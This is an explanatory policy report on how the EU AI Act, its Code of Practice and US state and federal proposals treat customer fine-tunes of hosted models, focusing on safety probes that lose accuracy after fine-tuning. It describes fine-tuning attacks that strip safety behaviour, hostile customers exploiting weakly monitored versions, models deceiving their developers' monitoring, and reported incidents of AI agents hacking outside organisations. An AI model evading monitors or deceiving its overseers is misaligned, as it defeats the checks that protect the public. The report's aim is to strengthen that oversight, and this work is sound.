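One chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Companies that put such models on the EU market must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

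The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most advanced and carries "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm to health, security or society. The company responsible must test the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Act calls this company the "provider". A legal provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Running a fine-tuning service is not enough, so when Thinking Machines Lab fine-tunes another company's model, that other company is normally the legal provider.

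The guidelines are not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The one-third threshold

A customer who modifies a general-purpose model can become the legal provider of the modified version. The European Commission considers this to happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

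For large language models, the guidelines offer an approximate formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters in the model, and D the number of tokens it trains on. Suppose a customer fine-tunes a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 million tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ = 1.2 × 10¹⁹

If the original model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁵, or 1.4 million times what the customer used. The table shows other amounts of data for the same model.

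| Training data | Operations | Position relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens (ten examples of 500 tokens) | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 billion times below |
| 10 million tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 million times below |
| 1 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 14,000 times below |
| 14 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | About equal |

These figures assume one pass through the data and updates to every weight. Low-rank adapters would reduce them somewhat. Three passes would triple them, but an ordinary job would still be far below the threshold.

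Customers of closed models often don't know how much compute the original model took to train. If they can't estimate it either, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The 10-million-token job still uses about 280,000 times less compute than that.

The Commission reasonably expects a modification above the compute threshold to change a model significantly. But using the threshold to exclude smaller modifications assumes that they rarely matter, which is wrong for safety behaviour. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed that a hostile customer can undermine it with very little training.

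There is still a good reason not to make every customer a legal provider. A customer whose model runs on someone else's machines can't see the model's weights or activations, so it couldn't refit a probe or check whether the old one still works. If that customer became the legal provider of a model with systemic risk, it would have to notify the Commission and take on all the risk duties. For other general-purpose models, its duties would cover only the modification.

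Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes the Commission's preliminary version of this rule, from April 2025, which used fixed thresholds. For a model with systemic risk, a customer would have become the legal provider after using about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to modify it, whatever the size of the original. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, assumed at the time that no existing downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk. The final guidelines say that few modifications may currently meet their criterion and that it is mainly forward-looking.

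A customer who fine-tunes on a small dataset can be fairly confident that the European Commission won't treat them as a legal provider, even if the result is a model much more willing to help with a biological attack. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third threshold. Such a harmful fine-tune could arguably count anyway, because the general test mentions systemic risk and the Commission calls the compute threshold only "indicative". However, the guidelines contain an explicit exception for unusually capable models below the 10²³ threshold and no matching exception for unusually harmful modifications.

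The customer may still have duties under other parts of the Act. For example, a customer who builds a system to screen job applicants may have to follow the rules for high-risk systems. These rules will apply from December 2, 2027, after a delay that Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes.

### Who modifies a model when the provider runs the training

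The one-third threshold applies when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. Under the final guidelines, further development by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. It counts as part of the original model's lifecycle, and the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk continues throughout.

Hosted fine-tuning is hard to classify because the customer supplies the data and the provider does the training.

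One can argue from the European Commission's guidelines that the provider is the modifier. The guidelines count later development "performed by the provider or on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model's lifecycle, and in a hosted job the provider's software changes the weights on the provider's machines. In a footnote, the Commission adds that an important factor may be "who has the control over the model's weights", and gives the example of fine-tuning through an API, the interface through which customers send requests. A customer of OpenAI or Google never receives the weights. The provider also chooses which training methods to offer, decides whether the finished model passes, and can shut it off.

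The customer is arguably the modifier because the training serves the customer's purposes. The customer chooses the data, orders the job and pays for it. The guidelines describe downstream actors as "distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf", and a customer fits that description. In one of the guidelines' examples, company A has company B develop a model and puts it on the market, which makes A the legal provider. By analogy, a fine-tuning service is a contractor carrying out the customer's modification.

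In the footnote, the Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment, says only that control of the weights "may be" important, and does not give an answer for the API example. The argument for the provider seems stronger where one company owns the base model, trains it and keeps the weights, because control of the weights is the only factor the Commission names. The contractor analogy is also imperfect because company A in the example puts the model on the market under its own name, while many customers use their fine-tunes only inside a product or their own business.

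Other arrangements are less clear, such as Microsoft fine-tuning OpenAI's models on its own cloud. If Microsoft does this on OpenAI's behalf, the results are versions of OpenAI's model. Otherwise, Microsoft and its customer are both downstream actors, and neither will come close to the threshold. A startup that fine-tunes another company's open-weight model is also a downstream actor and will also fall far below the threshold.

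In those cases the modified version has no new legal provider, but the original provider still has to account for fine-tuning. The Commission shifts responsibility above the one-third threshold partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect systemic risk. This implies that smaller modifications are foreseeable, and a company that sells fine-tuning does foresee them. If the provider counts as the modifier, it has to treat the customer's model as a version of its own. If the customer counts as the modifier, the provider still has to consider the effects of fine-tuning when it assesses the base model.

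### What the Code of Practice requires of the original provider

The Act sets out duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which says that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to meet the Act's requirements some other way.

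The Code's safety and security chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, matters most for monitors. It applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Google's probes for cyber misuse and Anthropic's for weapons concern two of these. A monitor for workplace harassment would probably fall outside the chapter, unless the provider had identified a related systemic risk.

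The chapter's glossary defines "model" broadly enough to include fine-tuned versions. One model may have many versions, including "versions fine-tuned for different purposes" and versions with different safeguards. The definition does not depend on who did the fine-tuning. However, it covers whichever versions the context requires. In risk assessment, this generally means the versions that together create the systemic risk, including at least:

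- the most advanced versions
- versions of these with few or no safeguards
- versions in wide use

A small customer's fine-tune of an old model probably doesn't qualify by itself, but a fine-tune of the provider's best model might if its safeguards no longer work. It might qualify even if the provider put a safeguard in place that performs badly, because the definition is meant to capture the versions that create risk, and the chapter calls for interpretation in light of that purpose.

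Measure 5.1 commits signatories to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". The robustness required depends partly on how the company distributes the model, so a company that lets anyone upload training data needs stronger protection against fine-tuning attacks than one that offers only a chatbot. The chapter's examples of safeguards include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs but not monitoring its activations, although the list is open-ended.

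The company also has to test whether its safeguards work, and the more its decision to release a model depends on a safeguard, the more thorough that test must be. Under Appendix 3.3, it has to consider whether anyone has got around the safeguard and how likely the safeguard's effectiveness is to change. A company that depends on a frozen probe and sells fine-tuning therefore has good reason to test the probe on fine-tuned models.

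These provisions apply to the base model even if the customer legally counts as the modifier of the fine-tune. They don't require a separate test of every fine-tune. A provider could, for example, test its probe on 50 varied fine-tunes and argue that the results are representative. CIFR's results support that approach for some kinds of misuse, but Duan's results show that one kind of monitor can fail much more often than another.

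### A stale monitor on one customer's model

Suppose a company that has signed the chapter justified releasing its 200-billion-parameter model partly by showing that a probe catches 80% of requests for help with serious cyberattacks, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The company then fine-tunes the model for an insurer on 10 million tokens of claims letters. On the insurer's version, the probe catches only 50% of these requests.

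The insurer does not become a legal provider, because its fine-tuning job is far below the threshold. The provider's earlier choices largely determine whether it has to discover the problem. Under Measure 1.2, signatories commit to running lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. The provider chooses these points and has to justify them in a written safety framework. They can be based on time, training compute, stages of development or who has access, among other things.

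The company could meet this commitment by making the end of every fine-tuning job a trigger point and adding the probe to its existing release check. Testing only the base model every few months would miss the insurer's problem. The chapter does not expressly rule out this approach, but the company would have trouble explaining why it tests the probe only on the model where it is least likely to be stale.

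Once the company knows about the drop to 50%, it has to decide whether its original justification for accepting the model's risks still holds. That justification is in the Model Report, which the company gives to the AI Office for each model with systemic risk. Under Measure 7.2, the report must explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined".

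One example in Measure 7.6 is a material change in the model's capabilities or behavioural tendencies, for instance from further post-training. This does not fit the insurer's model very well, because the monitor has become worse but training on claims letters may not have changed the model's ability to plan a cyberattack. However, the general test is whether the justification still holds, and the 80% figure was part of that justification. Measure 1.3 fits better, since its examples include safeguards that have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. Such a change can oblige the company to reassess its whole safety framework.

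It is harder to say whether one stale monitor is material. Suppose a share s of all harmful cyber requests goes to fine-tunes where the probe catches 50%, and the rest to models where it catches 80%. Overall recall is then

80% × (1 − s) + 50% × s

If the insurer's model receives 0.1% of the harmful requests, overall recall falls only to 79.97%, and the company can reasonably call the change immaterial. But if the same fault affects many fine-tunes that together receive 40% of those requests, recall falls to 68%. The glossary refers to versions "in aggregate", which suggests that the company should consider the combined effect and not dismiss each customer's model separately.

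This average also understates the danger from hostile customers. Someone who finds a version with a weak monitor can send all their harmful requests to it, so past traffic is a poor guide to the risk. One dangerous user may be enough to make a severe risk material.

The deadline for reassessment depends partly on who modified the model. If a deliberate change triggers an update, the provider must finish a full risk assessment and update its report before it releases the changed version. If the provider is the modifier, a hosted fine-tune looks like a deliberate change, so the provider would have to delay the release if fine-tuning caused a material loss of monitoring. If the customer is the modifier, the provider can argue that it needs to act only within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. That argument is weak if the provider learns of the problem from its own release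 check and serves the model anyway.

Fully assessing every customer's model would be impractical. The chapter suggests that evaluators usually need at least 20 business days, while a fine-tuning job can finish in minutes. But signatories may reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The most workable approach is probably to assess the fine-tuning service once and set limits for each customer model. The company could state in its Model Report that the justification holds only while the probe catches at least 75% of cyber requests. The insurer's model would then fail this condition, and the company could refit the probe, add another safeguard or refuse to serve the model.

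### Whether a fine-tune is "similarly safe"

Signatories can skip outside evaluations and the regular six-monthly report updates if a version is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed, called a safe reference model. The glossary treats each version separately in such comparisons, so a company could compare the insurer's model with its own base model.

Appendix 2 sets three conditions for each systemic risk. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. The new version must score no higher than the reference model on short tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences. There must also be no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

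The insurer's model probably meets the two conditions about harm scenarios and capabilities, because training on claims letters rarely makes a model better at hacking. The condition about safeguards is harder to meet. The provider knows that the probe now misses half of the harmful requests, up from a fifth, and would struggle to call the version similarly safe unless another safeguard makes up for this. Capability tests cannot reveal the problem because they do not measure the probe's performance.

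If the provider had never tested the probe on the insurer's model, it would not know of any difference, so a literal reading of "known" gives companies a reason not to test. Two other parts of the appendix limit this loophole. The status is unavailable if there are other reasonable grounds to believe that risk has materially increased, and the company has to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. Published evidence that probes often become unreliable after fine-tuning is a reason for doubt, though a company could reply that it comes mostly from small models and simpler probes. Measuring the probe's recall on the insurer's model would settle the question more convincingly than either argument.

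Any model on the market before the chapter was published can meet the first requirement for a safe reference model without a full assessment under the Code. The company must still know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A fine-tune of GPT-4.1 could therefore have a reference model that never went through the process required for newer models.

### Signatories and enforcement in late 2026

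All four companies that offered fine-tuning of their own or OpenAI's closed models in late 2026 have signed the Code. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon among the signatories, along with Anthropic and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

The Commission focuses on whether companies that sign the Code follow it, and may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act and can expect more requests for information, including about modifications to their models.

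The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic-risk models also received questions about their risk duties. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), and the Commission did not name the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*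 (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. That case also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers available if talks are not enough. These private talks could be a good place to ask how a company checks its monitors on customer models, but outsiders may never learn the answer. The office also has limited capacity. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July.

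Models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and this grace period covers their whole lifecycle. They include many that customers can still fine-tune, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. OpenAI will retire its fine-tunes of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 well before the 2027 deadline, and Microsoft's fine-tunes of all three models are due to be retired about two months after it. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash have no grace period, so the Commission can already ask whether a monitor still works after a customer fine-tunes one of them.

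## What US law, company frameworks and reform proposals say about derived models

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. The closest rules are state laws, mainly California's and New York's, which let each company decide how much a model must change before the company has to publish a new report. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt with derived models directly, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

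### SB 1047 and the "covered model derivative"

The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have applied to "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning one with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have become the developer of a new covered model. That fine-tuning threshold is 30% of the 10²⁶ operations that define a covered model, close to the European Commission's threshold of one-third.

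Smaller changes produced a "covered model derivative". The term included unmodified copies, copies changed in ways other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned below the compute limit at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition left out almost every customer fine-tune. The omission was probably a drafting mistake, because the bill's definition of "post-training modification" included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards regardless of cost, and developers had to test for the risks of such modifications. A customer fine-tune might still have qualified as a copy combined with other software, since customers usually run their models inside an application.

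SB 1047 went further than any current state law for the derivatives it covered. Before making a covered model or a derivative available, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards on both. It would also have had to re-evaluate those safeguards every year and hire an outside auditor. Several duties applied to derivatives "controlled by the developer", a phrase that fits fine-tunes running on the provider's machines.

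A failed monitor could have been a reportable incident before anyone was hurt, because the bill defined safety incidents to include a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. One stale probe on an insurer's model would probably not qualify, but the same failure across hundreds of fine-tuned models might.

### Whether a customer fine-tune is "substantially modified"

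The California Legislature passed a narrower law, *SB 53* (2025), the following year. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it leaves out SB 1047's annual audits and the duty to be able to shut a model down, among other provisions. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

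Fine-tuning does not make a customer a frontier developer, because the definition covers only those who have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. The insurer in the European example used about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one eight-millionth of the threshold. Companies that only host other companies' models appear to be exempt too. New York's law has the same definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), reads it as excluding companies that merely use, host or build on models developed by others.

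It is less clear whether the provider owes a new report for the customer's version. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it gives a third party access to use, copy or modify the model, or to combine it with other software. Opening a fine-tuning service is therefore a deployment, and serving the finished model to the customer appears to be another. The law also counts the compute from the original training run and any fine-tuning by the developer together. If the base model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the customer's version is also above the threshold.

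Because of the word "substantially", however, an ordinary customer fine-tune probably doesn't need its own report. Training on claims letters, for example, changes little that the public would care about. The report must also include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, so publishing one for every private fine-tune would reveal customers' plans and make the important reports harder to find. A fine-tune that no longer refuses harmful requests, or whose monitor no longer works, is a harder case because the law doesn't specify whether a substantial change means one in the weights, the capabilities or the safeguards.

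SB 53 lets large developers decide when a modified model needs a new report, but their frameworks must describe how they determine that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need one. A company could count only gains in capability, in which case a stale monitor would never lead to a new report. If it also counted the material loss of a safeguard, the insurer's model might qualify. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue don't have to publish a criterion.

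SB 53 is also limited by training compute and by the risks it covers. The base model in the European example, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, is presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model in California. The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's weapons classifiers fit this definition better than Google's cyber-misuse probes, which look for people who want help with an attack and may carry it out themselves.

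### Monitors as mitigations

SB 53 does not mention activation monitors, but it requires large developers to describe how they apply "mitigations", how they review whether these are adequate before deploying a model, and how they use outside parties to assess how well they work. A monitor is a mitigation, so a company could review it on the base model alone and still have a review to describe.

The ban on misleading statements may matter more. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Suppose a company announces that a probe catches 80% of requests for help with biological weapons on "our models", while its own tests show 50% on many customer fine-tunes. That statement looks misleading, and a careful company would name the version it tested. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the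 time, so a company that never tested its fine-tunes has a better defence than one that did. That defence weakens as evidence accumulates that probes become less accurate on fine-tuned models.

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which involve actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that a hostile customer has trained to disguise weapons advice might qualify, but a model whose probe stopped working reliably after fine-tuning on claims letters would not, because it used no deceptive techniques.

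### New York's version

New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's definitions and "substantially modified" trigger almost word for word.

The New York State Senate first passed a version of the bill that required developers to describe how they tested whether a model could "be modified" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The amendment removed that requirement, which concerned the base model but would have made companies study fine-tuning before release.

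A memo from the governor suggests that New York expected original developers to report incidents involving models that others had modified. The memo, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when "an unaffiliated third party" had modified the model. The reporting section of S. 8828 does not contain this language, so the memo is only indirect evidence of what the law means. This allowance also fits downloaded models better than hosted ones, since a provider that runs the customer's model can examine it.

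| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a fine-tuning customer becomes a developer | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million | Own training compute above 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
| Provider's duty for smaller fine-tunes | Safeguards for derivatives, though the wording may exclude cheap ones | New report if "substantially modified" | Same as California |
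| Monitor failure that has harmed nobody | Possibly reportable | Reportable only if the model deceived its developer | Same as California |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. This makes specific promises in a framework enforceable, but also gives companies a reason to promise little.

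Regulators could still clarify what triggers these laws. New York's law provides for rulemaking. According to a California State Assembly analysis, California's legislators dropped a plan to let the attorney general change which developers the law covers by regulation, and instead required the Department of Technology to make recommendations on scope in an annual report. In September 2026, Rob Reich and Deirdre Mulligan sent the department proposals for carrying out the law, in a paper listed by Stanford HAI. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

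### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stronger federal rules, but none had become law by early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would require model cards, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

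The July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. By December, a revised version would no longer override stronger state laws, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

The bill grew out of a discussion draft that defined incidents differently. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft did not require actual harm, which could make it easier to treat a failed safeguard as reportable. But the draft's definition also left out models that deceive their developer's monitoring, the only case in the state laws that comes close to a monitor failure.

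Transformer described two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If "release" included each customer fine-tune, even a week's wait for approval would make most fine-tuning services impractical. If it meant only the base model, the government would be approving safeguards that might not work on the versions customers use. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The evaluators could ask to see a probe's recall on a sample of customer models, which no outsider can do today. The liability rule would give a provider a strong reason to keep its monitors accurate if a customer's version counted as the provider's model.

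### What a company's promise attaches to

SB 53 gave legal force to safety frameworks that AI companies had been publishing voluntarily, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies very probably count as large frontier developers, so California can hold them to what they write. The law requires a developer's framework to apply to its frontier models, but it doesn't settle whether a customer's fine-tuned version is one of them. Whether a commitment covers that version therefore depends heavily on how the company worded it.

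| The promise attaches to | Is the insurer's version covered? | Natural trigger for a new test |
|---|---|---|
| A named model, as released | Probably not | Release of the next named model |
| A model family | Only if the family includes versions trained for customers | A change the company considers significant |
| Every version the company serves | Yes | The end of each fine-tuning job |

The companies' published monitor results each cover one named model. Google's error rates are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's attack tests are for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company could defend even a promise about "our models" with evidence from the named model alone, unless the promise also specified when to test again.

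*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI took some account of modification in early 2025, before SB 53. Google DeepMind left a safety margin in its capability assessments. Anthropic tested how its models performed with software that lets them work as agents. OpenAI limited the rate of fine-tuning, and its terms of use prohibited getting around safety features. These practices address what a modified model can do and what a customer is allowed to do, but they don't show whether a monitor still works on the modified model.

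A buffer could in principle cover monitors too. If a company needs a probe to catch at least 75% of harmful requests and expects fine-tuning to lower that rate by up to 12 percentage points, the probe has to catch 87% on the base model. But Duan's monitor for harmful requests lost a median of 10 points of recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, and that figure includes quantized models, which changed little. A 12-point buffer might fail on nearly half of customer fine-tunes, and most probes couldn't catch enough harmful requests on the base model to allow a buffer big enough for the worst cases.

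### Updating the Future of Life Institute's comparison

A 2025 indicator from the Future of Life Institute compares which models companies protect, release or open to fine-tuning. The last column of the table updates the indicator's entries for three companies.

| Company | Leading model in the indicator | Open to fine-tuning in 2025 | Open to fine-tuning in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | Listed through Amazon in May 2026, version unspecified |
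| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Three GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini for existing customers; GPT-5 through Microsoft, with approval |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Five Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, including 2.5 Pro | Gemini models, including 3.5 Flash |

In 2025, Google let customers fine-tune its leading model, while Anthropic and OpenAI offered only older or smaller ones. This restriction limited the damage a hostile customer could do. That protection weakens if companies open newer models to fine-tuning, as OpenAI has with GPT-5, although it has released stronger models since.

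The indicator lists safety mitigations as "in place" for Google's and Anthropic's fine-tuning. It has no such remark for OpenAI, which was nevertheless running its 13-category release check at the time, so a missing remark is weak evidence that a company had no protection. The indicator also doesn't grade how well any mitigation works after fine-tuning. It would be more useful to list the share of served fine-tunes on which the company had measured each monitor. For the indicator's open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's and Meta's, that share could only cover hosted copies.

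### Regulating the customer or the provider

Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked who should carry the legal duty when one company (the "downstream developer") modifies a model made by another (the "upstream developer"). Governments could regulate downstream developers, regulate upstream developers, or rely on guidance and existing liability law.

Direct regulation would let an authority act against a customer who deliberately removed safeguards, without waiting for the provider to act. However, there are many customers. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which allows modification, grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Compliance costs would burden the smallest customers most, and a customer with only API access can't inspect or repair the model's internal safeguards.

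Some filter would have to pick out the risky customers, and every filter Williams and colleagues consider has a weakness. Compute is easy to measure, but a compute limit misses attacks that use little compute, and a customer can stop just below it. A rule about the type of data must separate weapons-related biology from ordinary biology. Testing the modified model's capabilities is a better guide to risk but is possible only after training. The criterion most relevant to stale monitors is whether the original model's safety case still holds. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument relied on a probe that catches 80% of attacks, a fall to 50% after fine-tuning would undermine it.

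Under their proposed test, a customer would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the customer either intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk. Such a customer would have to register and show that the modified model was still safe enough.

The insurer would normally fall outside this test because it doesn't know that fine-tuning on its claims letters weakened a probe. A warning from the provider could change that, because an explicit warning from the original developer is one of the suggested signs of unacceptable risk. The insurer could then have a duty it has no means of carrying out. A hostile customer would clearly fall within the test but is unlikely to register.

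Williams and colleagues recommend that any regulation of original developers include duties to reduce the risks of modification, such as vetting customers, restricting some kinds of fine-tuning, and testing how modification could increase risk. They also suggest requiring the developer to watch for compromised safeguards and revoke access when it finds any. For activation monitors, this last duty works only if the provider tests the probe separately, because a provider that relies on a frozen probe to detect trouble may miss it if fine-tuning has compromised the probe itself.

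There are serious objections to regulating providers. Providers might ban useful modifications to protect themselves, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove that they were monitoring them. A company might also escape regulation by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning, unless the law covers whoever ultimately controls the work. The broadest objection is that original developers can't predict every modification. This objection is strong for downloaded models but weaker for hosted fine-tuning, where the provider has the finished model and can measure it instead of making predictions.

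Liability law might encourage such measurement, but it applies only after someone is harmed. The victim would have to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm, usually without access to the company's records. A measured recall figure for the model involved would be valuable evidence, so a cautious company has a reason not to measure it. Official guidance could counter this, since courts may consider it when deciding what reasonable care requires.

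For now, Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both groups and close tracking of harm from modified models. They would add narrow duties for customers if those measures fail. This order makes sense for activation monitors because only the provider can revalidate them.

### Lessons from altered medicines and modified aircraft

The same paper looks at industries where changes to approved products are already regulated. A company that makes a generic drug must show that the drug is equivalent to the original, including in its active ingredient, dosage form and strength. The maker of an approved drug also needs permission for major changes. In the EU and Britain, it can make a minor change, such as a small manufacturing adjustment, by notifying the regulator, but it needs prior approval for a change that could affect safety or quality.

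Aviation has similar tiers of approval. A new aircraft design needs a type certificate. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to an existing design needs a supplemental certificate, and to get one it must test how the change affects the whole aircraft. A very extensive redesign may need a new type certificate.

The best idea to borrow is that the provider has to test the combination it will serve, not only each part. An adapter trained on harmless letters can pass every check on its own data, and a probe can pass every check on the base model, yet the two may still fail when combined.

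The distinction between minor and major changes is harder to apply to language models. Aircraft engineers can usually tell in advance that new wingtips matter more than new seat covers, but the size of a change to a language model is a poor guide to its effect, as the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. A regulator that exempted small changes would therefore exempt some of the worst ones. Regulators also have no obvious equivalent of a drug's active ingredient to compare, since a frozen probe's false-alarm rate can triple between two models with nearly identical activations.

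Drug approval also differs in scale. One approval can cover millions of identical pills, so a long review costs little per patient. A fine-tuned model may serve one company for a month before that company trains another. Europe's Code of Practice suggests 20 business days for evaluators, and at that rate reviewing 10,000 fine-tunes one after another would take 200,000 business days. Only an automated test is fast enough, so regulators would have to approve the test instead of each model.

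A third difference is who applies for approval. Drug makers and aircraft modifiers can examine their own products and submit the evidence, but a fine-tuning customer can't inspect its model's internals. The provider can, but it may have a commercial interest in the model passing quickly. Some customers may also want the safeguards to fail, whereas aviation regulators don't usually face applicants who want a part to fail.

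Rules for chemicals and food are better suited to dealing with hostile customers. In the EU, sellers of chemicals that can be made into explosives must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and must report suspicious orders. EU food businesses must be able to identify who supplied each product and who bought it, so they can trace contaminated ingredients. A provider could keep a similar record of the base model, adapter, probe and threshold behind each customer's model. If it later discovered that a probe failed after one kind of training, it could identify every affected model the same day.

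### Terms for a commitment on customer models

A company could close most of these gaps with a short commitment. It might promise the following:

> Before serving a customer fine-tune, we will test every monitor that our case for releasing the base model relies on. We will repeat the test when the model, monitor or threshold changes, and at least every six months. Each monitor must catch at least 75% of harmful test requests with no more than 1% false alarms. If one fails, we will use a tested substitute or stop serving the model. We will publish the totals every year.

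The promise covers every served version, including the extra checkpoints that some services save and models that customers have fine-tuned more than once. Cost is the obvious objection. A test with 250 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts of 500 tokens each processes 875,000 tokens. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token and training takes about 6, so for the insurer's job of 10 million tokens the test adds

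(2 × 875,000) / (6 × 10,000,000) ≈ 3%

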